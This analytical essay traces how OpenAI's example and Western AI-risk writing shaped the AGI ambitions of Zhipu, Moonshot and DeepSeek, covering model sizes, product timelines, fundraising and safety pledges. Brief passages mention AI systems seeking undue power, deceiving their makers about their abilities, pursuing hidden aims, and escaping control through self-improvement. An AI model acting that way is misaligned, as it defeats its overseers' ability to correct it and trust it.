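Liang cited OpenAI as a precedent when Yu pressed him in May 2023 on the cost of research. He said OpenAI's early investors had not thought about returns and had invested because they wanted to. Later he told her to look at how much OpenAI had spent before its breakthrough. His claim about investors was true of the 2015 donors, who could not expect a return from a non-profit, but less true of those who came after 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit. Liang already had his own reasons for wanting to do research, so he probably used the precedent more to defend his decision than to make it.

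### The method: GPT-3 as the measure

The evidence of borrowing is strongest for the technical method, especially at Zhipu. Zeng and colleagues set out in 2022 to build an open model "at least as good as GPT-3", and they took its width of 12,288 from GPT-3. A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it.

The width helps to explain why GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters. The team wanted the finished model to run on a single server with eight A100 chips of 40 gigabytes each, or 320 gigabytes in all. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, which is too much, while 130 billion take up 260. A transformer's size is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, so the team could keep GPT-3's width and save memory by using fewer layers:

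GPT-3: 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

GLM-130B: 12 × 70 × 12,288² ≈ 127 billion

Most of the small remainder is the table that turns tokens into numbers. By its dimensions, then, GLM-130B is close to a shorter GPT-3.

In other respects, Zeng and colleagues did not copy OpenAI. They kept their own blank-filling method instead of using GPT-style training, and they also drew on work from other laboratories. DeepNorm, which stopped the training from collapsing, came from researchers at Microsoft, and the team followed work at Google in mixing a few practice tasks into the training text. OpenAI had not published enough for anyone to copy GPT-3 exactly, and one of the team's aims was to find out how to train such a model.

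After ChatGPT came out, Tang presented Zhipu's whole range of models side by side with OpenAI's in *ChatGLM*, a 2023 slide deck subtitled "An Alternative to ChatGPT". In 2024 Tang added the two companies' custom assistants to the comparison, OpenAI's GPTs and Zhipu's GLMs.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Tsinghua and Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Making images | DALL·E, January 2021 | CogView, May 2021 |
| Writing code | Codex, July 2021 | CodeGeeX, September 2022 |
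| Answering with web search | WebGPT, December 2021 | WebGLM, mid-2023 |
| Conversation | ChatGPT, November 2022 | ChatGLM, March 2023 |
| Understanding images | GPT-4V, September 2023 | GLM-4V, early 2024 |
| Custom assistants | GPTs, November 2023 | GLMs, January 2024 |

OpenAI was first every time. The delay fell from more than a year for code and web search to two months for the custom assistants, whose name leaves little doubt that they were modeled on OpenAI's. CogView is a less clear case. Four months is a short time to design, train and write up a large image generator, so the team may have begun before OpenAI announced DALL·E. Tang also had a reason to stress the similarities, because a foreign audience that knew ChatGPT would immediately understand what ChatGLM was for.

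Tang also criticised OpenAI in the slides, writing that the techniques behind GPT had become "a secret to all" and presenting ChatGLM as a way to open the secret up. Zhipu did so only in part. It released a small version with 6.2 billion parameters, which people had downloaded more than ten million times by late 2023, but sold access to the 130-billion-parameter version and later to GLM-4. OpenAI also sold access to ChatGPT, but did not release a small version for free.

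Zhipu also borrowed OpenAI's measures of progress. In 2025 its chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, told a technology fair that the company aligned itself with OpenAI's five levels of AGI, according to TechNode. OpenAI's scale, which became public in July 2024, runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has his own five-level scale, which ends in full consciousness. Both scales have reasoning as the second level, but OpenAI's does not require consciousness at any level. OpenAI's scale is easier to explain to customers, which may be why Zhang Fan used it. Tang's 2024 slides also included OpenAI's term "SuperAlignment" as a step towards AGI.

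Yang acknowledged that AI companies shared much of their method. He told Overseas Unicorn that AGI technology has three layers. The bottom layer is the scaling law and next-token prediction, which he said were the same for every company, though OpenAI was ahead because it had invested in them for four or five years. The middle layer contains the unsolved problems behind his two milestones, and the top layer consists of abilities such as long context and planning. Yang expected Moonshot to catch up gradually in the bottom layer and to distinguish itself in the layers above. He had learned to rely on scale while at Google, so his ideas about the bottom layer did not come only from OpenAI.

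DeepSeek started in much the same way, with Liang's plan to reproduce GPT-4. He expected large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by 2024, because OpenAI had shown which approach to take and much of the research was public. A year later, DeepSeek went beyond reproduction by redesigning the attention mechanism in V2. But V2 was still a transformer, and it relied on the bet OpenAI had made before most others, that a transformer trained on enough text would become generally capable.

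### The organisation: Yang learned more from OpenAI than Liang did

Yang had OpenAI in mind when he designed Moonshot. When Tencent News asked whether OpenAI was the prototype for the new kind of organisation he thought AGI required, he called it the most mature one so far, though still evolving. He also commented on Microsoft's offer to give Altman his own team after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Yang thought this was much less attractive than running OpenAI, because it is very difficult to build a new organisation inside an old culture. The same reasoning supports founding Moonshot as an independent company.

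Yang wanted a commercial company rather than a research institute, so he did not copy the non-profit structure OpenAI announced in 2015. His model was OpenAI as it was in 2023, when it had an enormously popular product and a profit-making arm.

DeepSeek's structure owes more to High-Flyer than to OpenAI. OpenAI introduced itself in 2015 with a list of well-known researchers, while Liang preferred new graduates and people with a year or two of experience. He told 于 that the hedge fund had always hired this way. Neither he nor his core team had any experience of quantitative trading when they began, and one of the fund's two main salespeople had exported German machinery. Liang had seen inexperienced people succeed in trading and expected the same in AI. DeepSeek's researchers are also largely free to follow their own ideas. OpenAI may have worked in a similar way at times, but High-Flyer's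 history is enough to explain DeepSeek's approach.

Liang's clearest denial is his reply to a question about Bell Labs in the unconfirmed transcript of May 2026. He said "We have no model to imitate," in Momentum Works' translation, and that the company had chosen each step by weighing the advantages and disadvantages in its actual circumstances. He said DeepSeek differed from Bell Labs because it had to make money to survive. Nobody had asked him about OpenAI, and his reply concerns only the organisation, so it does not conflict with his plan three years earlier to reproduce GPT-4. Few founders would tell investors that they had copied another company, but this denial fits what is known about High-Flyer.

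### "Chinese OpenAI"

The Tencent News interviewer asked Yang whether he wanted to create the "Chinese OpenAI". Yang said this was not very accurate, because he did not want to build the Chinese version of anything and did not necessarily want to build an OpenAI. He thought a real AGI company would have to be global, since one that survived only because its home market was protected would not last. He also believed that a company greater than OpenAI would exist one day.

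He told Overseas Unicorn that the difference was one of values. Moonshot hoped to combine "OpenAI's technology idealism" (ChinaTalk's translation) with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. He said that a company indifferent to commercial value would find it very hard to make a great product. His examples of OpenAI's weaknesses were also mostly about products. Its image generator was a generation behind Midjourney's, and ChatGPT gave much the same answer to a question no matter who asked it or when, because it learned so little about its users.

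Yang concedes part of what he rejects, because half of his formula is OpenAI. The contrast has also weakened. In 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI has to build products that help people do increasingly valuable work, and Yang could have written the same about Kimi. The two companies seem to have moved towards the same combination from different starting points, although Yang announced that aim from the beginning.

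Liang was more detached. Yu asked him in 2024 whether the lack of a GPT-5 meant that progress was slowing down. He said the industry was meeting expectations, and added OpenAI不是神, "OpenAI is not a god", so it would not necessarily always be in front. He attributed OpenAI's success partly to a few historical coincidences, and said that keeping its models closed could not stop others from catching up. Although these remarks are about OpenAI's lead rather than what he had learned from it, they suggest that he did not regard its next model as a plan for his own. He was already working on a new structure for DeepSeek's models.

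### The month when investors would pay

ChatGPT influenced the timing far more clearly than the goal. Yang was already looking for people and discussing ideas when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He spent a month or two in the United States that winter, where he found people in Silicon Valley excited and anxious, and still awake at two in the morning. One night he calculated the computing power he would need to train a model and serve its users, and concluded that he had to raise at least 100 million dollars within a few months. He told few people, because almost nobody would have thought it possible.

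He began raising money in February 2023 and believed no other month would have worked. In December or January, investors had not yet understood what ChatGPT meant, and by April he would have been too late. Researchers became easier to hire in March and April, once they too understood what ChatGPT meant. The first round raised less than 100 million dollars, but the two rounds of 2023 together raised almost 2 billion yuan, or nearly 300 million dollars.

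The window was probably longer than Yang remembers, at least for famous founders. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, announced a new company on 20 March and was still gathering capital and computing power (Lv, *Kai-Fu Lee Sets Up New Venture to Drive AI 2.0 Beyond ChatGPT*, 2023). On 10 April Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, launched Baichuan with 50 million dollars (TechNode, *Sogou founder joins ChatGPT race with new AI venture*, 2023). That was half of what Yang thought he needed, but it was still available in April. Yang was about 30 and much less well known, so for him the window may have been as short as he remembers.

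On 11 April, SenseTime (2023), until then best known for face recognition, presented a strategy for "advancing AGI" together with a new family of models. High-Flyer published its announcement three days later. By then a Chinese company could announce an interest in AGI without seeming eccentric, so using the term is weak evidence of how serious any of them was.

Liang told Yu that his company had started hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. The availability of funding was less of a reason for him than for Yang. He talked to outside funders in early 2023 but found that venture capitalists wanted products quickly and a way to sell their shares. ChatGPT had made them willing to pay for large models, but not for the kind of research he had in mind. High-Flyer paid for it instead, and Liang said the fund could, if necessary, redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan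 it gave to charity every year.

### Without ChatGPT

If OpenAI had developed GPT-3 but never released ChatGPT, and no other chatbot had caused the same excitement, which of the three companies would still have declared an AGI mission by the end of 2024?

Zhipu probably would have adopted an AGI mission without OpenAI's example. It already had the staff, a large model, new funding and a slogan about machines that think like humans. Tang might have kept talking about cognition for longer, but he could easily have come to describe his existing work as a way to reach AGI.

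For DeepSeek the chances look about even. According to 于, Liang was convinced as a student, around 2008, that AI would change the world, and High-Flyer founded a separate AI company in 2019. By 2021 the fund also had its 10,000 chips. It had another reason to look beyond trading, since regulatory crackdowns had caused losses at High-Flyer and many similar funds, as Fortune (2025) reports. All this makes some large research project likely. But the fund is not known to have declared an AGI mission in its AI company's first three years, and it began hiring for one only after ChatGPT had become popular. Liang might have spent several more years on financial markets and general AI tools before he declared AGI the goal.

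Without ChatGPT, Moonshot probably would not have existed. Yang believed in language models long before ChatGPT and might have tried to start a company anyway. But by his own account, he needed money and people that became available only because of ChatGPT, and even a month after its release it was still too early to raise the money. Without it, he would more likely have stayed at Recurrent AI or joined a large laboratory where he did not set the mission.

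If OpenAI had never existed, more would have changed than if only ChatGPT had been missing. GPT-3 had influenced Zhipu, Wu Dao and Liang before ChatGPT came out. Google might have built similar models by itself, and DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, had been aiming at general intelligence since 2010. But DeepMind belonged to one of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI was the example of an independent company that raised money for AGI and then found hundreds of millions of users. Without that example, a founder who had only a few weeks to convince investors could hardly have done so.

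## Did the ambition come from Western ideas about AI risk?

Writers who warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity could have influenced the Chinese founders directly, if Liang, Yang or Tang read their arguments or met people who believed them. The influence could also have been indirect, because these arguments helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI, whose results then inspired people in China who may never have read about AI risk.

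The books reached China early enough to have influenced the founders directly. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known work on the subject. Its Chinese edition came out in 2015, four years before Zhipu started and eight before Moonshot and DeepSeek. Such books did inspire some people in China, including the doctoral student who traced his dream of building an intelligent robot to Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. None of the three founders is known to have told a similar story.

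### From the risk writers to ChatGPT

The indirect route starts with people who first wanted to build AGI and later came to fear it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to create superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that superhuman AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute began working on how to make it safe.

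Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to a colleague in the early 2000s. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by asking whether building such machines is a good idea. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He was already building AI at DeepMind, which he had founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman.

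Few investors wanted to fund AGI research at the time. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major backer, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a fierce critic of his company, so he may have exaggerated, but the meeting with Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind.

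Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to ChinaTalk, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Google's Larry Page told Hassabis he could spend his best years building up resources like Google's or use Google's right away. The sale worried Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Musk recommended it, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman praised the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which later came out in a lawsuit, shows how fear of AI can become a reason to build it. OpenAI opened seven months after Altman sent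 it.

ChatGPT also came out of safety research. In 2017 Legg, Dario Amodei of OpenAI and several colleagues published a way to teach a program what people want when nobody can write it down as a rule. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to act in ways the network rated highly. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI reported applying the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Amodei has also said that he wanted larger language models partly because small ones were too weak for this kind of research.

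### How much depended on fear of AI

The risk writers mattered much more at some points in this chain than at others. Hassabis had wanted to build general AI since long before he met Thiel, so DeepMind would probably have existed without the risk writers, though perhaps later and with less money. OpenAI depended on them most. Musk and Altman both cited the danger of AI as a reason for starting it, and without that concern Musk might not have objected to Google owning DeepMind. But the researchers they hired, such as Ilya Sutskever, wanted to build AGI anyway, and some might have found another backer.

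GPT-3 depended on the transformer, which a team at Google invented while working on machine translation. The risk writers also had no part in AlexNet, the network that Liang considers the start of the new era. Yang learned to prefer scale while at Google, not at OpenAI or DeepMind. Ordinary AI research was therefore an important influence on both men.

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, someone else would probably have released a similar product within a few years. Google had described capable chatbots in 2020 and 2021 but kept them from the public, partly out of concern for safety and its reputation. It also had a profitable search engine, so it had less reason than OpenAI to take the risk. Even a one-year delay would have mattered to Yang, who believed he had only one month to raise money.

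By the time the Western influence on these founders reached China, it was mainly a working chatbot and evidence that scaling up models improved them. They could respond to both without knowing why anyone had started OpenAI.

### What Yang said when asked about danger

Interviewers asked Yang about this several times in February 2024, so we don't have to infer his views from silence. Tencent News asked what he thought of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had repeatedly called for more attention to AI safety. Yang said Hinton's concern showed "great confidence" in how far the technology would advance, and called him the opposite of LeCun. He compared the two scientists by how powerful they expected AI to become and did not address what Hinton feared.

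A warning heard in this way can encourage somebody who wants to build AGI. But Hinton began his public warnings in May 2023, two months after Yang founded Moonshot, so they cannot have been Yang's reason for founding it. Yang had also written a paper with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer who now warns of extinction, but Bengio also began warning publicly in 2023, years after they worked together.

The interviewer then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he became the head of an AI empire. He replied that the conditions for thinking about this did not yet exist, but that Moonshot would gladly work with others in society and put more safety measures into its models. When asked which outcome of AGI he would least like to see, he said he was rather optimistic and did not name one.

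Overseas Unicorn had asked Yang how AGI would ultimately affect society. He expected higher productivity, changes in culture and values, and fewer people working for money, with more time for what he called the spiritual world. The interviewers also mentioned that Anthropic stresses explainability, or understanding why a model gives a particular answer. Yang treated this as a matter of users' trust, and said a model that never made things up would need no explanation. He did not mention the concern of researchers who worry about losing control, that a model could give correct answers for years while pursuing an aim its developers never intended. They want explanations so that they can discover such an aim before the model acts on it.

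Yang's most violent image in the Tencent interview was about business. He warned that start-ups with narrow products could suffer a "dimension-reduction strike" (降维打击). The phrase comes from a Liu Cixin novel in which such a weapon destroys the solar system, but in Chinese business talk it means that a rival has made a company's product pointless. Yang was thinking of the companies whose customer-service software became obsolete when GPT arrived.

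He had certainly heard arguments based on fear by January 2026, when he told the AGI-Next summit that people could not let fear stop progress. David Deutsch's book, which he was reading in 2025, would have given him reasons to resist those arguments.

### Liang's silence and a colleague's warning

ChinaTalk observed that DeepSeek's slogan about curiosity leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity. High-Flyer's 2023 announcement had at least mentioned benefits for all humanity. In the July 2024 interview, Liang came closest to mentioning a harm when he said, while explaining why parents had come to value education, that even driving a taxi might soon stop being a way to earn a living. The interviewer never asked whether AGI could be dangerous, and neither did anyone in the four-hour meeting with investors, if the leaked transcript is complete.

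Liang's talk of a "singularity" and of self-iteration in the transcript does echo older ideas about superintelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, adding that people would need the machine to be docile enough to stay under control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky built much of their case on the same process. Liang describes the process but leaves out the warning. He could have found the idea elsewhere, though, because the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had spread an optimistic version of the singularity in books that Chinese readers could buy.

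Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, has warned publicly about AI. In November 2025 he represented the company at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, its first public appearance in almost a year, and said he was pessimistic about AI's future effect on humanity, TechCentral (2025) reported. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he was still "extremely positive about the technology" itself. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* reports his view that AI could begin replacing some of people's work in five to ten years and take over most of it in ten to twenty, and that technology companies would then have to act as "defenders".

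This shows that at least one senior person at DeepSeek worries about the consequences and that the company let him say so at a government-organised event. But he was talking about unemployment, which people have feared machines would cause for two centuries. He did not say in these reports that AI might escape control, and he was speaking two and a half years after High-Flyer announced its AGI mission.

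### The pledges, and Zhipu as a partial exception

Zhipu has had much more contact with AI risk ideas than the other two companies. In October 2023, Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Zhipu also grew out of Tsinghua, which may be why the organisers reached it.

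The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, among the signatories of the statement from the second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that, among other things, no AI system should seek undue power, deceive its makers about its abilities, or be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Tang's plan of July 2026 makes full self-training a priority, which comes close to breaking the rule on self-improvement. The plan need not break that rule, because engineers can approve and supervise each round of training, but Zhipu has not explained publicly where it would stop.

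Two months after the Beijing meeting, Zhipu joined 15 other companies in making voluntary commitments, which were announced at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's announcement says the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) explains that Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI were the Chinese companies added when the list grew in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

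In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance, which is under China's technology ministry, published a domestic pledge called *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, with 17 companies as the first signatories. Signatories agree to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. DeepSeek signed under a legal name that the English version translates as "Beijing DeepQuest".

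| | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Zhang Peng signed | No signature known | No signature known |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Signed | Signed | Not among the first 17 |
| Safety grade, December 2025 | D | D | Not assessed |
| Safety grade, July 2026 | D- | F | Not assessed |

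The domestic pledge is weak evidence of what DeepSeek believes. Singer points out that the alliance's earlier pledges became a basis for regulation, so a company had good reason to sign regardless of what it thought of the risks. The pledge closely resembles the Seoul commitments but lacks their central requirement, that companies set limits in advance and say what they will do if a model reaches them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from a second round in 2025. It may be unfair to count this against DeepSeek, because the second document seems to have been a plan for further work that no company yet had to sign, and DeepSeek had reportedly just disclosed how it was carrying out the first.

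Zhipu's signing at Seoul is more informative, because other Chinese companies had the chance to sign and did not. But an important part of the agreement was that signatories would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by the American evaluation group METR, includes Zhipu among those that had not done so.

The grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu's leaders had begun speaking more explicitly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and that the company was preparing a plan for it. DeepSeek's employees, it noted, had also become more outspoken about the risks of the most advanced models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu still had no published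 framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers called Zhipu's habit of deferring to government guidance "complete passivity" and made the same complaint about DeepSeek, which had not answered the institute's survey.

Both companies received an F for existential safety, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company scored above a D+. The index mostly measures what companies publish and do, so the grades are weak evidence of what motivated the founders. A company founded out of concern for humanity could still deserve an F.

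Zhipu's AGI ambition came before every known sign of its contact with AI risk ideas. Tang was interested in general AI by 2021, and AGI was in his slides by August 2023. The first dialogue took place that October. In 2024, Zhang signed the red lines and OpenAI's word "SuperAlignment" appeared in Tang's slides. Zhipu took up AI risk as something that a company already working towards AGI ought to deal with, and TechNode reported that safety was among the company's research priorities by July 2026.

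### What a founder in China could say

Liang's silence about AI risk is limited evidence that he wasn't worried, because a worried founder might also have said nothing. People raising money rarely discuss the chance that their product will end civilisation, although Altman and Amodei have done so and raised a great deal. Liang also gives few interviews, and nobody asked him about the risk.

Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, writes that Chen's warning touched on a subject Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, by which she means AI's harm to society and jobs. Loss of control seems to have been easier to discuss, at least for senior scientists, so a founder who raised it in 2025 would have been joining respected figures. At the World AI Conference that July, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI might escape control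 by repeatedly improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. China had also launched a national association for AI safety and development in February, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that discussion of catastrophic risks in the country had become more concrete.

But he might not have said where he got the idea. Singer argues that a concept in Chinese policy lasts only if people can trace it to distinctively Chinese roots. A founder who learned to think about AGI from Bostrom would therefore have had some reason to talk about Chinese innovation or curiosity instead. By 2026 the subject was even more awkward, because American laboratories were stressing the dangers of China's progress in AI. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at that year's conference, and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed timed to coincide with it, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. A Chinese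 founder who spoke of AI as a threat could have sounded like he was repeating an American argument for holding China back.

Liang's silence about danger should therefore lower our confidence in direct influence, but not to zero. Suppose a founder influenced by the risk arguments would have a 40% chance of not mentioning danger in two interviews and an investor meeting, and a founder who had never cared about those arguments would have a 95% chance. Liang's silence then divides the odds of direct influence by about 2.4, so someone who initially thought it 20% likely should now think it about 10% likely.

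Yang's case is clearer. He declined a chance to talk about danger, and he has described in detail what convinced him, including his time at Google and the success of next-token prediction. He may have picked up the idea that AGI would be enormously important from the general conversation in Silicon Valley, but by the winter of 2022 people there were mostly talking about ChatGPT.

### If the West had talked less about AGI

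Less talk about AI risk would have made the biggest difference before 2015, when it could still have prevented OpenAI from starting. Suppose that without the risk writers there would have been a 70% chance of no OpenAI or anything like it and, in that case, a 50% chance that by the end of 2024 no other company would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. The chance of both is 35%. Multiplying this by the chance that a given company would then have had no AGI mission gives the chance that the risk writers made the difference for that company.

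| Company | Chance of no AGI mission by the end of 2024, if nothing like ChatGPT had appeared | Chance that the risk writers made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 80% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 50% | About 18% |
| Zhipu | 25% | About 9% |

The inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If Google would almost certainly have kept its chatbots private, the 50% becomes 90% and Moonshot's figure rises to about 50%. The estimate also leaves out GPT-3, which had already influenced all three founders before ChatGPT. But it is hard to get a high figure for Zhipu or DeepSeek, because the influence had to pass through several steps and either company could have decided to pursue AGI for other reasons.

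Less Western talk about AI after 2023 would have changed the founders' aims very little, because they and their investors could see what the models did. When Tang told his employees in July 2026 that "the giant wave has arrived", as The Standard translates it, he was responding to the speed of the technology. He would have had the same reason to hurry without Western talk of superintelligence. Less talk about danger would more likely have changed Zhipu's safety promises. Without the dialogues and the Seoul summit, Zhang would have had no red lines to sign, and Tang might not have put safety among his priorities.
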